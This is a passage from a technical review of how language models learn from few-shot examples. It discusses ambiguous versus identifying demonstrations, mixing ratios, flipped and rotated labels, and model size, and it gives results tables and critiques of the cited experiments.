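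Poor use of examples was easy to correct by further training. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci (continued its training, which changes its weights) on only 272 prompts, 68 for each of four of the six tasks. Each prompt contained between four and 20 examples. On the two tasks left out of the fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model did as well as text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. A control model trained on the same kinds of sentence, but with only one feature varying in each prompt, did not improve at all. Davinci therefore needed practice at telling two plausible features apart, not just practice with the format, and this skill carried over to features absent from the fine-tuning data.

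Models could not always state the rules they followed. After 20 examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category. The models sometimes named it for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other features, including ones they had labeled accurately.

A small test outside the benchmark shows that one added example can be enough to determine which feature a model follows. Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for named people. Both examples in the prompt used Japanese names and a data centre in Japan, so the correct location could have been Japan for everyone or could have depended on the name. When given Indian, Greek or white American names, the model chose the Japanese centre only some of the time, and it chose another centre most often for white American names. After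 one more example paired a name from the same group with the Japanese centre, the model was nearly perfect on other names from that group. The model had no firm default between the two rules, and both were easy for it to apply.

### Ambiguous and identifying examples in newer models

Tong and colleagues compared example pools on two more recent models, Qwen's 30-billion- and 235-billion-parameter systems. One task was to name a country's sport, and the other was to name a person associated with a company. Each task had a pool of ten ambiguous pairs and a pool of ten identifying pairs, which are more informative. In the sports task, the identifying pairs used distinctive national or traditional sports. Both pools had the same test questions.

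| Task and model | Pool | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 30B | Ambiguous | 12.2% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| | Identifying | 17.6% | 41.0% | 55.9% |
| Sports, 235B | Ambiguous | 26.5% | 26.7% | 20.2% |
| | Identifying | 42.1% | 54.2% | 60.2% |
| People, 30B | Ambiguous | 73.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| | Identifying | 90.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| People, 235B | Ambiguous | 71.3% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
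| | Identifying | 94.0% | 93.1% | 84.5% |

On the sports task, adding ambiguous examples barely changed accuracy, while adding identifying ones raised it a great deal. For the smaller model, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of example grew from 5 points with two examples to 40 with eight. On the people task, the gap stayed at about 17 points for the smaller model and shrank slightly for the larger one, whose accuracy fell with more examples of either kind. Tong and colleagues' conclusion that the gap generally widens with more examples therefore fits only the sports task. The models probably favoured the intended rule on the people task from the start, since accuracy was over 70% with just two ambiguous examples, and this left less room for more examples to raise it.

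The experiment is also limited as a test of competing features because Tong and colleagues marked answers right or wrong against a single key, without recording whether the wrong answers followed a rival rule. The two pools contain different countries and companies, so the identifying pairs might have been better examples for other reasons, such as the models knowing those facts better. Each figure in the table is based on roughly 170 prompts.

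A later experiment by Tong and colleagues removes these problems by giving up natural language altogether. They trained five small two-layer networks to work out which operation (addition, subtraction or multiplication) produced a series of answers, where each answer is the remainder after division by 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so it is fully ambiguous. The disambiguating pairs give three different answers. About one answer in 20 was wrong. The researchers varied the mixing ratio and the total separately, with these error rates:

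| Share of disambiguating examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55.8% | 45.2% | 28.7% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 43.8% | 25.3% | 10.7% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 18.3% | 6.3% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A 16-example prompt with a 25% rate of disambiguating examples contains four of them on average, and the error is 28.7%. Lengthening the prompt to 64 examples at the same rate quadruples the average number of disambiguating examples and cuts the error to 4.8%. Keeping the prompt at 16 examples and making all of them disambiguating gives the same increase but cuts the error to 1.4%. The number of disambiguating examples matters most, but the same number reduces the error more in a short prompt that contains no other examples.

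Chance accounts for some of that. The researchers drew the examples at random, so a prompt of 16 at 25% will sometimes contain only one or two disambiguating examples. A rough calculation from the bottom row of the table suggests that this variation alone would raise the error from 18.3%, the figure for four pure examples, to about 22%. The measured error was 28.7%, so the ambiguous examples seem to have raised it too. However, (0, 0) was rare in training, so the networks may have done worse simply because a prompt full of zeros was unfamiliar. Although the networks were built only for this task, they needed more than 16 disambiguating examples to bring their error below 1%, while an ideal learner needs two.

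The chance selection of examples matters even more when there are many possible rules. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) drew several series of examples for each rule and computed how many examples it took to rule out every alternative. Which examples were drawn accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in that number, and the rule itself accounted for the rest. A hundred examples were enough to identify the rule in nearly every series, and 200 were enough in all those tested. These counts show when the examples contain enough information to identify the rule, and a model may need more. Given how much the results varied with the examples drawn, the three sets of demonstrations per condition in the experiment on reviews seem rather few.

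No published study appears to have repeated either Si and colleagues' feature comparison or AmbiBench on a current model. Studies of language models have also tended to use a single proportion of disambiguating examples. The experiments on arithmetic networks tested intermediate proportions, but those networks are not language models. It is unknown how many disambiguating examples it would take to move a 2026 model from following sentiment to following punctuation.

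### Why some features are harder to reach

The strength of a model's default only partly explains the differences. Si and colleagues found that all their methods worked best when a model already leaned towards the intended feature or had no clear preference, and worst against a strong default. But on the toxicity data, text-davinci-002 had almost no preference, with an average accuracy of 54.1% on the rival features, and eight disambiguating examples raised this only to 68.3%. On the reviews, the same number of examples raised accuracy on topic from 7.6% to 99.3%. The starting point predicts little about the other review features either, since capitals, length and punctuation all began below 2% and ended at 43.8%, 23.9% and 2.0% respectively.

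How easily a model detects the alternative feature probably matters more. Topic runs through the whole text of a review, and a language model has to follow it to predict the next word. A final exclamation mark is one symbol among many, and an exact word count appears nowhere in the text. Si and colleagues make a similar suggestion about word overlap between two sentences, another feature whose use their methods barely changed. They did not test whether the models could learn punctuation or length from prompts in which sentiment varied freely, so it is hard to tell whether the models failed to detect these features or detected them but still followed sentiment. The weak effect of the instructions suggests that they failed to detect them, because a model that could easily read the final punctuation mark should have scored higher than about 15% after being told to use it.

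Detection also matters for the default feature, because a model can keep following a default only if it can apply it. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, took demonstrations for one label from the longest texts in a dataset and for the other label from the shortest, so that both length and the real task fitted every example. They gave Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo between two and 32 such examples. The models generally began to rely on length at around eight examples, and the effect usually grew with more. One of the main tasks was deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, using pairs that other researchers had designed to be difficult.

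The odds calculation, which this appears to contradict, assumes that the learner can apply both rules perfectly. Under that assumption, ambiguous examples never favour either feature. But suppose a model misjudges one pair of sentences in three. A third of the labels then contradict the meaning rule as the model applies it, while every label agrees with length, so examples that the experimenter considers ambiguous are evidence for length to the model. This would also explain why the examples did so little to shift a GPT-3 model from sentiment to length in the reviews, where it could judge sentiment almost without error. On the harder question of whether one sentence follows from another, davinci had no clear preference to begin with and followed length 52.3% of the time.

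Defaults from a little fine-tuning are weaker than defaults like sentiment. Schoch and Ji also fine-tuned Llama 3 on 200 examples in which one label always went with short texts, which gave the model a length bias. Sixteen demonstrations in the prompt with the opposite pairing counteracted it.

Instruction tuning clearly changes which feature a model follows by default. Given ambiguous examples that fit both the logical relation between two sentences and the genre of the text, davinci followed genre 88.5% of the time and text-davinci-002 only 34.1%. The effect on how far examples move a model is less clear. Examples moved text-davinci-002 less than davinci on length and punctuation in reviews, yet its average gain from eight disambiguating examples, across all the data, was slightly larger. On AmbiBench, training with human feedback greatly helped a model of davinci's size but hurt one of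 curie's size. Davinci and text-davinci-002 also differed in their original training data, so instruction tuning may not explain all the differences between them.

Research on the inner workings of newer, smaller models suggests how a few informative examples can outweigh many ambiguous ones. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that collect information about the task from the examples, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The combined output of these heads, called a function vector, can make the model perform the task even in a prompt without examples. This vector was close to a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples. In ordinary prompts, later examples had more weight. In prompts with two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one, the heads gave more attention to the unambiguous ones, so a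 third of the examples probably supplied more than a third of the signal.

Informative examples can be identified only by comparing them with the others, and the model does seem to make this comparison. When Wang and colleagues allowed information to pass between examples, attention concentrated further on the unambiguous ones. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) had earlier cut the connections between examples in Gemma 2. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy without them on three of five tasks, but they were crucial on prompts that the researchers had designed to fit two tasks.

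Ambiguous examples can also strengthen the rival rule directly. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) used prompts meant to make a model name the maker of a product, as in "Gmail: Google". Some of the prompts included pairs such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where the answer could be the missile's maker or its country. These pairs weakened the activity of the attention heads that handle makers and activated the ones that handle countries. In this model, each such pair therefore counted partly against the intended rule and would raise the number of clear examples needed.

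## Experiments that vary the mixing ratio

Researchers varied the mix of examples in training data before they varied it in prompts. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes. The labels fitted both a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ended in "ing", and a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contained "the". Four linguistic and five surface features gave 20 pairs. In further runs, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences (10, 30 or 100 out of 10,000) with disambiguating sentences, whose labels fitted only the linguistic feature.

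The study compared the public RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, with 12 versions trained for the study on between one million and one billion words. Models trained on more text needed fewer disambiguating examples.

| Words of original training text | Share at which the linguistic feature overtook the surface feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not completely, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
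| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly there already at 0% |

Warstadt and colleagues call this change a phase transition, although they tested only four shares, including zero, which is too few to show how abrupt it was. The results also differed between feature pairs. When irregular past-tense verbs competed with title-case spelling, the public RoBERTa needed only 10 disambiguating examples, while the versions trained on 100 million and one billion words needed 100. The researchers had first checked that the models could learn each feature by itself, so the differences reflect which feature the models preferred. Si and colleagues did not make this check for their reviews.

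Few-shot prompts can't reproduce such small shares, because one example in 16 is already 6%. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights to reduce errors, so once the model has learned the surface feature, the ambiguous sentences cause almost no further change, while the rare disambiguating ones still cause large corrections. With the usual loss function, the correction to the model's output is 99 times as large for a sentence it gets wrong with 99% confidence as for one it gets right with 99% confidence. Warstadt and colleagues also went through the training set five times. A prompted model gets no such correction for the examples that its default gets wrong.

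This difference probably helps explain why, in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone worked very poorly on a task with swapped labels and fine-tuning worked much better. The task was to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The 10 examples that were enough for RoBERTa are therefore a poor guide to how many a prompt would need.

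### Sentences with two valid readings

In "The man saw the boy with the telescope", either the man or the boy may have the telescope. Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, asked models to translate such sentences into logical formulas, which force a choice between the readings. Each prompt contained ten examples of one type of ambiguity. The researchers varied the share of examples with a given reading from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and tested 100 sentences at each step, each with its own shuffled prompt.

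Both readings are acceptable. When three people chose between the readings of 80 sentences, all three agreed on only 42. A prompt that mixes the readings is therefore good evidence that both are in use, and it is sensible for a model to give them in the same proportions as the prompt, as the ratio-matching learner described earlier does.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measure how closely the outputs follow the prompt's proportions with this score:

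$$\text{FDM} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big(|p_0(r) - r| + |p_1(r) - (1-r)|\Big)$$

R is the set of 11 values of r, the share of examples with reading 0. p₀(r) and p₁(r) are the shares of test sentences for which the model writes the formula for reading 0 and reading 1, respectively. A perfect match scores 0. A second score, FIM, averages the squared difference between r and the probability the model gives reading 0 when it must choose between the two formulas.

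A model that always gives the same reading would score 1.00 on FDM and 0.35 on FIM. A model that picks at random would score 0.55 and 0.10. A model that always gives the more common reading in its prompt, and splits evenly when the two are tied at five each, would score 0.36 and 0.05. The table shows the scores of Codegen, a model trained on code, and Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of Llama.

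| Ambiguity | Example | Codegen 16B, FDM | Codegen 16B, FIM | Vicuna 13B, FDM | Vicuna 13B, FIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every cow saw a dog | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Inverse scope | A cow saw every dog | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Conjunction | The man drank and ate or swam | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Attachment | The man saw the boy with the telescope | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
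| Pronoun | Mary saw the woman and she smiled | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The two scope ambiguities come closest to a proportional curve. With the 2-billion-parameter Codegen, each reading's share of the output rose almost exactly in line with its share of the prompt. Without any such examples, the models had strongly favoured one reading of these sentences, but ten examples were enough to override that preference. On the other ambiguities the curve also rose, but never reached 100%. For pronouns, Codegen's probabilities scored no better than a constant 50% would. Some of the high FDM scores reflect trouble writing correct formulas. Llama 13B never wrote a correct one and so had an FDM score of 1.00 throughout, yet its FIM scores were among the best.

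The output share, like feature accuracy, counts only the answer that a model finds most probable, so a share of 70% must come from differences between the prompts. A model that only copied the reading of the last example would match the prompt's proportions perfectly on average, because shuffling puts each reading last as often as its share of the examples. If that model were fully confident, it would score 0.15 on FIM. The scores for scope are much better than that, which rules out pure copying, but recency bias could still account for part of the match.

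In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed examples of two tasks in each prompt, such as translating a number into German or into Italian, and measured the probability the model gave to each task's answer. As the mix changed, the probabilities from Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) changed roughly in proportion. But equal shares did not guarantee equal probabilities. Given 20 examples each of sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, the 70-billion-parameter version gave one of the four answers 52% and the others between 11% and 22%. Among Qwen 1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally matched the mix better.

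Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on prompts that each contained only one task. When they then gave it an even mix of two tasks, it split its probability about evenly between the two tasks' answers. Because this model had never been trained on mixed prompts, a proportional curve doesn't show that a model has inferred that two rules are in use. A simpler explanation is that the model averages the tasks. In Llama 3, the internal vector that represents the task lay between the vectors for the pure tasks, at a position that depended on the mix. Such an average depends on the ratio of the examples and hardly at all on their number.

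Averages over many runs can look proportional even when no single run is. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models short texts with nine invented nouns. Some of the nouns took the plural ending "-ka", and the rest took exceptional endings. The models then had to pluralize new nouns.

| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
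| Share of plural occurrences with "-ka" | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| "-ka" on new nouns, o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| "-ka" on new nouns, gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| "-ka" on new nouns, human adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| "-ka" on new nouns, children | 91.7% | 16.9% |

The average for o3-mini, a reasoning model, closely matched the share of occurrences, but individual runs tended to use "-ka" either nearly always or hardly ever. Ma and Xu call the model's behavior probability matching, which describes the average better than the runs. The much steeper drop for gpt-4o suggests that it responded more to the number of different nouns with each ending. With 15 runs per condition, these figures are rough.

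### Partly flipped labels and model size

Flipped labels contradict what the words mean, unlike mixed readings, where both answers are correct. Wei and colleagues raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 100% in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class (32 in total on two-class tasks) and scored the answers against the unflipped labels.

Each learner in the earlier theory would produce a different curve. A ratio-matching learner's accuracy would fall in a nearly straight line from almost 100% to almost 0% as more labels were flipped. A learner that looks for a single rule might expect one label in ten to be wrong and start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the ordinary labels. It would switch abruptly once 18 of the 32 labels (56%) were flipped. Starting odds of a million to one would only raise that threshold to 20. A flat curve would mean that the learner learns almost nothing from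 the labels.

The large models' accuracy dropped well below chance as flipped labels outnumbered ordinary ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with every label flipped. An equally accurate model that had fully adopted the reversed labels would have scored 9.7%, so text-davinci-002 seems to have followed them on roughly five items in six. The small models' accuracy stayed nearly flat and often remained above 50% even when every label was flipped, so these models seem to have learned very little from each label.

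Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override the usual meaning of labels as they get larger. Part of this evidence is circular, because the researchers classed all the original GPT-3 models as "small", including the 175-billion-parameter davinci, on the grounds that their accuracy fell to chance but not below it. PaLM is a better test because its 8-, 62- and 540-billion-parameter versions had the same training data. Their lowest accuracy was 31%, when every label was flipped. No instruction-tuned version fell below chance at any ratio, so size is not the only influence.

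Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the experiment on five tasks with 16 demonstrations and Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy again fell further in the larger models, and the pattern was at least as strong in the base models as in the chat versions. They attribute the larger drop to the number of features a model uses. Small models use only the most important features, while large models also use minor ones, which help if they matter to the task but otherwise let in more noise.

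They prove this for a one-layer network that predicts a number from several inputs. The network's size is r, the number of hidden features it can use. If its training prompts were long enough, its expected error is approximately

$$\|\xi\|^2 + \frac{(r+1)\|s\|^2 + r\|\xi\|^2 + r\sigma^2}{M}$$

M is the number of demonstrations, and σ² is the amount of random error in their labels. The vector s is the part of the task that depends on the features the network uses, and ξ is the part the network leaves out. The lengths of both vectors are weighted by how much each feature varies. A larger network leaves out less, so ξ shrinks, but the label-noise term rσ²/M grows. This term doubles when r doubles and halves when M doubles.

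Some evidence from real models fits this account. When Shi and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into the inputs, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the original text, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both the original and the inserted text. But the theory can explain only why a few wrong labels hurt a large model more, not why a small model ignores labels that are all reversed. The small network in the proof makes a prediction proportional to the labels, so reversing every label reverses the prediction, whatever the network's size. Real models' resistance to reversed labels probably comes from the familiar meanings of "positive" and "negative", which have no counterpart in the toy tasks.

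Small models still resist inverted labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3% accuracy with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with eight inverted ones. The inverted labels changed some of its answers but did not make it adopt the reversed rule.

### Noise or signal

A model that ignores the labels can produce a flat curve that looks like robustness to noise. Testing how a model treats a minority of contrary examples therefore requires a task that it can do only by reading the examples. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used two such tasks, working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for and learning the meaning of invented words. They tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with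 up to eight examples, and changed one example so that it followed a different rule.

The one contrary example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. The loss persisted even with seven correct examples in the prompt. On the arithmetic task, when an answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer followed the contrary example's rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. The models were therefore treating the contrary example as evidence about which rule to follow. At seven to one, a learner that assumes a single rule and expects 10% of examples to be wrong would favour the majority rule by more than 500,000 to 1, while a learner that matches the ratio of examples would follow the minority rule about one time in eight. The average loss is much closer to the second prediction, although it also includes shorter prompts.

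Jiao and colleagues detected both rules in the models' middle layers, but a clear preference for one appeared only in the last layers. When they switched off five to ten of the attention heads involved, accuracy on the altered prompts improved by up to 11% in relative terms. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that wrong examples do more harm near the end of the prompt, and that the disturbance from an earlier one fades as correct examples follow it. But it also found in-context learning notably robust to noisy demonstrations overall.

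Training can teach a model to treat a minority of examples as noise. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), small models trained from scratch reached 100% accuracy although 20% of the labels in their prompts had the wrong sign, and they still generalised well at 40%. The items they had to predict kept their correct labels. When the researchers flipped some of those labels too, accuracy on new data stayed around 50% in one of the settings with many input dimensions. Training with correct target labels rewards a model for ignoring errors in its prompt. Training on ordinary text often rewards the opposite, because an odd detail can be a clue to what comes next. This may be why the pretrained models gave the contrary example so much weight.

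A single example can also matter because it is the only one with its label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples, each labelled "cat" or "dog", and tested them on descriptions of dogs. Qwen3-8B got 86% right when the labels were balanced, 42% when seven of the eight said "cat", and 0% when all eight did. The final drop to 0% probably happened because "dog" was missing from the prompt, not because the model switched from one rule to another. When the labels in the prompt were assorted nonsense words, four models gave those words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. A model is very unlikely to answer with a label that isn't in the prompt, and one example with that label is enough to make it a possible answer. Competing-feature prompts avoid this problem as long as both labels appear in them.

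A model can tell whether contrary examples are errors from their pattern, but not from the ratio alone. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the inputs are the numbers 1 to 16, and in the simplest cases the label is 1 from some threshold upwards. Each label has an 8% chance of being flipped. One odd label is unremarkable, but the probability that chance alone flips two given labels for the same input is only 0.64%. In one example, 16 labels fit a threshold at 4 except for two at input 15. The exact calculation gives a 71% probability that the labels follow a different kind of rule, in which the label returns to 0 above some point, and a 21% probability that some inputs are isolated exceptions.

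Such failures only partly affected language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models' label predictions shifted, but when Li and colleagues asked them whether to pay for a predictor that also considers the richer rules, the history of failures did not change their choice. Wei and colleagues chose which labels to flip at random, which makes a minority of flips look like noise. If all the flipped labels belonged to restaurant reviews, for example, a careful learner could recognise a rule at a much lower ratio of flipped labels.

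### Separating count from ratio

The full sweeps by Wei, Shi, Liu and Stengel-Eskin and their colleagues each used a fixed total of between 8 and 32 examples, so none of them can separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the mixing ratio. Comparing the sweeps doesn't help, because they also differ in models and tasks.

Three prompts would be enough for a first test of a single model. The table gives the probability that each of two learners follows the new rule. The single-rule learner assumes a 10% error rate and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the new rule, while the ratio-matching learner has no initial preference.

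| Examples for new rule : old rule | Ratio | Surplus | Single rule | Ratio matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 7 | 56% | 2 | 16% | 56% |
| 18 : 14 | 56% | 4 | 79% | 56% |
| 17 : 15 | 53% | 2 | 16% | 53% |

Comparing the first two prompts, which differ only in length, distinguishes the learners only near the mixing ratio at which the single-rule learner would switch rules. When 75% of the examples support the new rule, that learner would already follow it almost completely in both prompts. An experimenter would therefore have to find the switching ratio first.

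A model that gives little weight to all but the most recent examples will look like a ratio matcher even if it is inferring a single rule, because lengthening the prompt at a fixed ratio will soon stop adding evidence. Gupta and colleagues found that models discount part of the evidence from a series of coin flips. Comparing prompts that end with an example of the new rule to prompts that end with an example of the old one would show how large the recency effect is.

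For competing features, adding ambiguous examples would also change the ratio without changing the number of contrary examples, but flipped-label prompts have no equivalent of an ambiguous example. Nobody seems to have published either comparison, or even a full sweep of ratios, for a large 2026 model. The recent experiments on contrary examples and label shares used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

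## Few-shot experiments in which models resist reversed labels

When every demonstration in a prompt has a flipped label, the mixing ratio is 100% and only the number of demonstrations can vary. Every demonstration then supports the flipped rule, so an ideal learner would eventually follow it as readily as the ordinary one. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that real models' accuracy with flipped labels rose above chance but then levelled off, usually below their accuracy with ordinary labels. This is the strongest evidence that adding examples eventually stops helping.

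Kossen and colleagues tested ten models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families. Their nine datasets included film reviews, hate speech, financial news, news topics and several tasks about pairs of sentences. They used each dataset with default labels (the ordinary ones), arbitrary labels (A and B, assigned either way round) and flipped labels. For datasets with more than two classes, they rotated the labels, so that sports stories were labelled "business" and business stories "science and technology". They counted the flipped answer as correct, unlike the experiments on partly flipped prompts, so a high score means the model adopted the new rule.

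A language model predicts each word of its prompt, including the labels, from the words before it. One pass through a long prompt therefore shows how well the model predicts the first label, the second, and so on. Kossen and colleagues used this to measure accuracy at every number of demonstrations, from zero to as many as fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in. The window was only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Llama and Falcon and 4,096 for Llama 2. Llama 2 could fit 140 sentences from film reviews, but Llama could fit only 13 examples of one sentence-pair task.

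The models learned arbitrary labels (A and B) more slowly than default labels and faster than flipped ones. This order makes sense because the usual meaning of the words helps with default labels, is irrelevant to A and B, and works against flipped labels. Swapping A and B made little difference. The next table shows how far Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters still was from its performance with default labels when the context window was full. The last column uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one label and 0.69 nats when it is split evenly between two.

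| Task | Classes | Demonstrations | Accuracy lost with flipped labels | Entropy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 2 | 140 | 2 points | 0.17 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 2 | 79 | 1 point | 0.10 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 76 | 0 points | 0.26 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 73 | 13 points | 0.40 |
| Medical question pairs | 2 | 47 | 11 points | 0.24 |
| News topic | 4 | 45 | 51 points | 1.00 |

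On the first three tasks, the model's answers had almost completely switched to the flipped labels, and the plateau appears mainly in its confidence. An extra 0.17 nats is roughly the difference between being 97% and 91% sure of an answer. On news topics, however, flipped labels halved the model's accuracy. That prompt had only about 11 examples per class, compared with 70 for film reviews, and the model had to learn four new pairings instead of one swap. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

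### The case for a permanent effect

Kossen and colleagues argue that more examples are unlikely to close the gap, because the curves flattened before the context window was full. They conclude that examples in a prompt cannot overcome the permanent effect of the label relationships a model learns in pretraining, its original training on large amounts of text.

Two checks support the idea that pretraining causes the gap. The researchers made a new task from their own private messages, in which the model had to identify which of two people wrote each one. No model could have seen these messages in training, and swapping the two names made much less difference than swapping familiar labels did on most other tasks. A large gap also remained after the researchers calibrated the models' probabilities to remove any general bias toward one label.

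It is harder to establish whether the effect would persist with more examples. If every doubling of the number of examples brings the same gain, going from 2 to 64 examples brings five such gains and going from 64 to 128 brings only one, so the last part of the curve looks flat although learning continues. Kossen and colleagues could not lengthen the prompts to check, because performance deteriorates once the text exceeds the model's context window. They present the effect as a limitation of in-context learning itself. That was fair for the models of 2023, but the result may reflect the limit on prompt length rather than a limit on what examples can teach.

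Telling the models about the flip didn't remove the plateau either. Before the examples, the researchers either explained that "negative means positive and positive means negative", told the model to ignore all prior knowledge, or told it to flip the meaning of all answers. On film reviews, the first and third instructions helped Llama 65B and Falcon 40B when there were few examples, but the advantage disappeared with more examples, sometimes after a dip in performance. The instructions had surprisingly little effect on Llama 2 70B. Kossen and colleagues expected that a more capable model might reverse all its answers on instruction alone, but doubted that any wording would achieve this in the models they tested.

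A smaller experiment shows that the models can give a flipped label when the prompt repeats the answer often enough. Kossen and colleagues took prompts with ten film reviews and inserted the test review, with its flipped label, among the examples. One copy improved accuracy but did not make it perfect, even though the model could have copied the answer. With four copies, accuracy was perfect. The models therefore have difficulty applying the flipped rule to reviews that are not in the prompt, and a single contradictory label does not always override the label they would otherwise give.

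Another experiment suggests how a real plateau could arise. Kossen and colleagues changed the rule partway through the prompt, from default to flipped labels or the reverse, and compared the results with a prompt that alternated between the two. After equal numbers of each, the model usually favored the rule of the later examples. If a model discounts older examples in this way, their combined influence has a limit. For instance, if each example counts 5% less than the one after it, even an endless prompt has no more influence than 20 examples at full weight.

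### Smaller models and shorter prompts

*Semantic Anchors* (November 2025) makes a stronger claim than Kossen and colleagues, based on much shorter prompts. It concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot redefine label words from a few examples. The paper tested eight models of this size, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight tasks with one, two, four or eight examples.

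*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* describes each model's answers with three measures of alignment. Truth alignment is ordinary accuracy. Prior alignment is how often an answer matches the one the model gave without examples, and prompt alignment is how often it matches the rule in the examples. A fourth measure, the semantic override rate, is meant to show whether the model has learned the flipped rule:

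$$\text{override rate} = P(y = y^{*} \text{ and } y = \tilde{y})$$

Here y is the model's answer, y* is the true label and ỹ is the flipped label. An answer counts toward the rate only if it matches both labels. The two labels always differ, so the rate is zero for any model, even one that flips every label perfectly. The paper reports this zero for every model and task as its main result, but it is not evidence that models resist flipped labels.

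The useful measure is prompt alignment, which is how often a model gives the flipped label. With two classes, it equals 100% minus accuracy, so it can be calculated for each model from the paper's accuracy figures for film reviews.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
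| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |

None of these curves has levelled off. When the prompt grew from four examples to eight, the base Llama model went from following the flipped labels on a third of the reviews to nearly two thirds. That was still below its accuracy of about 92% with ordinary examples, so it had not fully adopted the flipped rule. Film reviews were among the clearer cases. On some other tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the base model showed no steady trend.

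Rotated labels were again harder than swapped ones. On news topics, eight examples lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy to 43.9%, but the model gave the rotated label only 20.8% of the time, and the remaining third of its answers matched neither rule. The examples had weakened the labels' ordinary meanings without teaching the model the new ones, much as in the experiment on news topics with Llama 2.

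The prompts also made the task harder than Kossen and colleagues' main experiment did. Each began with a normal instruction, such as to classify a review's sentiment as POS or NEG, even when the examples contradicted it. The models therefore had to overcome a written instruction as well as the meaning of the words. The experiment can show that eight examples are often too few under these conditions, but not where learning stops.

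Other work suggests that small models are probably not strictly unable to learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, could learn them on tasks that depend on understanding a text, such as detecting hate speech. Some of these small models used state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word. All the models improved with more examples, although standard attention-based models improved the most. This improvement shows that the examples moved the models toward the flipped rule, but not that the models fully adopted it.

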